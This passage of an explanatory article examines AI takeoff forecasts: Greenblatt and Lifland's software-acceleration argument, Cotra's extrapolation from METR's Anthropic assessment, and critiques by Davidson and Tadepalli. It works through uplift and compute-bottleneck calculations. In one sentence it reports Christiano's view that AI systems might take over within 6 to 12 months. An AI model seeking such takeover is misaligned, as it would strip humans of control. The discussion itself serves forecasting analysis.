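Greenblatt's main claim about takeoff is that if fully automated research made algorithmic progress more than 20 times faster, a company would probably fit at least three years of overall AI progress into one. The reasoning is that improvements would have to get harder to find remarkably quickly to cancel such a large initial speed-up within a year. In the post on slow companies, Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the company reaches this initial speed-up before 2032, proceeds at full speed and meets no outside obstacles.

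A rough calculation supports this. Suppose software provides two thirds of ordinary progress and larger training runs keep providing the rest at the old pace. Three years of overall progress then require about four years' worth of software progress. The company would finish that in ten weeks at 20 times the old pace. The claim would still hold if the average pace of software progress over the year were only a fifth of its starting value.

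If software efficiency used to triple each year, AI labour grows in proportion to it, and the elasticity of progress to labour is one half, the company would fall short of three years' progress in one only if the returns, r, were below about 0.45 with compute fixed. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models with fixed compute is 0.63, which would give about four and a half years of progress in one. Progress would slow throughout that year, but it would start fast enough to reach that total.

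However, the claim applies only if a company reaches a multiplier of 20, which a company with a ceiling of 5.7 could never do. Someone who expects a tight compute bottleneck can therefore accept the claim and still expect a slow takeoff. Greenblatt and Lifland also expect growth in compute to slow by around 2030. If automation came after that, algorithmic progress would be 20 times a slower normal pace, and the same company would achieve less in a year.

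In the comments on the post, a critic suggested that an automated company might not be able to run enough near-frontier experiments. Greenblatt replied that the company could choose a smaller target, such as a training run of 10^25 operations, and run many experiments near that size. This might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress were 20 times faster than before, the company would make up that loss in about eleven weeks. The critic agreed that the strategy was plausible, though it would not help with ideas that work only in more capable models.

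Three or four years of progress would be a large change. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that if AI can do all AI research four years after their 2025 post, four years of progress will have been enough to get there from o3, an OpenAI model of that time.

### Cotra's extrapolation and the responses

On November 6, 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation starts from an estimated tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic. Better AI should speed up research there further, which should bring the next improvement sooner.

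The example at the start of this section shows how such a short forecast can arise, although it is not Cotra's calculation. With a starting uplift of 10 and steady bottlenecks, the first step takes 0.32 years and eight steps take almost exactly one year. The total time for any number of steps is less than 1.1 years. If bottlenecks tighten instead, the company completes fewer than three steps in the first year. The same uplift can therefore lead to a forecast of either superintelligence or an unusually productive year, depending on whether the elasticity stays at one half.

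Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and says it depends on the acceleration compounding. The uplift of ten is a rough estimate from a very simple model, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment.

Some forecasters reached similar conclusions. Mowshowitz thought a naive extrapolation put full automation of AI research less than a year away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks it possible that AI systems will take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shifted his forecast less, to superintelligence by 2030.

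Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. Davidson concludes that the first link is much stronger than expected, the third a bit stronger, and the second only slightly stronger. A doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labour hardly helps, but not against a ceiling at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. Likewise, in the example, progress at an uplift of 4 is 2.0 times as fast with steady bottlenecks and 1.8 times as fast with tightening ones, a difference far too small for METR's data to detect. Davidson now considers acceleration after full automation more likely but thinks it could still go either way.

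In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also disputes the starting point. Under Redwood Research's formula, if experiment compute grew to twice its trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli also finds a large uplift hard to believe, because if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experiment compute, to losing its best models.

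OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30 percent of compute or 40 percent of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This is the gain over an older model, so the total uplift from AI must be larger. People may also find it hard to imagine losing half their colleagues. But Tadepalli suspects that people exaggerate when asked directly for a multiple, which this question avoids.

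Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR's assessment covers only AI research. If someone expects slow feedback from other fields to hold back superintelligence, faster research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their mind. This objection would apply even if Cotra's uplift of ten were exactly right.

The dispute about uplift matters less to Cotra's extrapolation than it first appears. If bottlenecks hold steady and uplift still doubles with each step, starting at 1.3 instead of 10 raises the maximum total time for any number of steps from about 1.1 years to 3. A lower uplift today may also mean that uplift is growing more slowly, which would lengthen the total further. Tightening bottlenecks would instead limit the company to 5.7 years' worth of progress a year, however high its uplift becomes.
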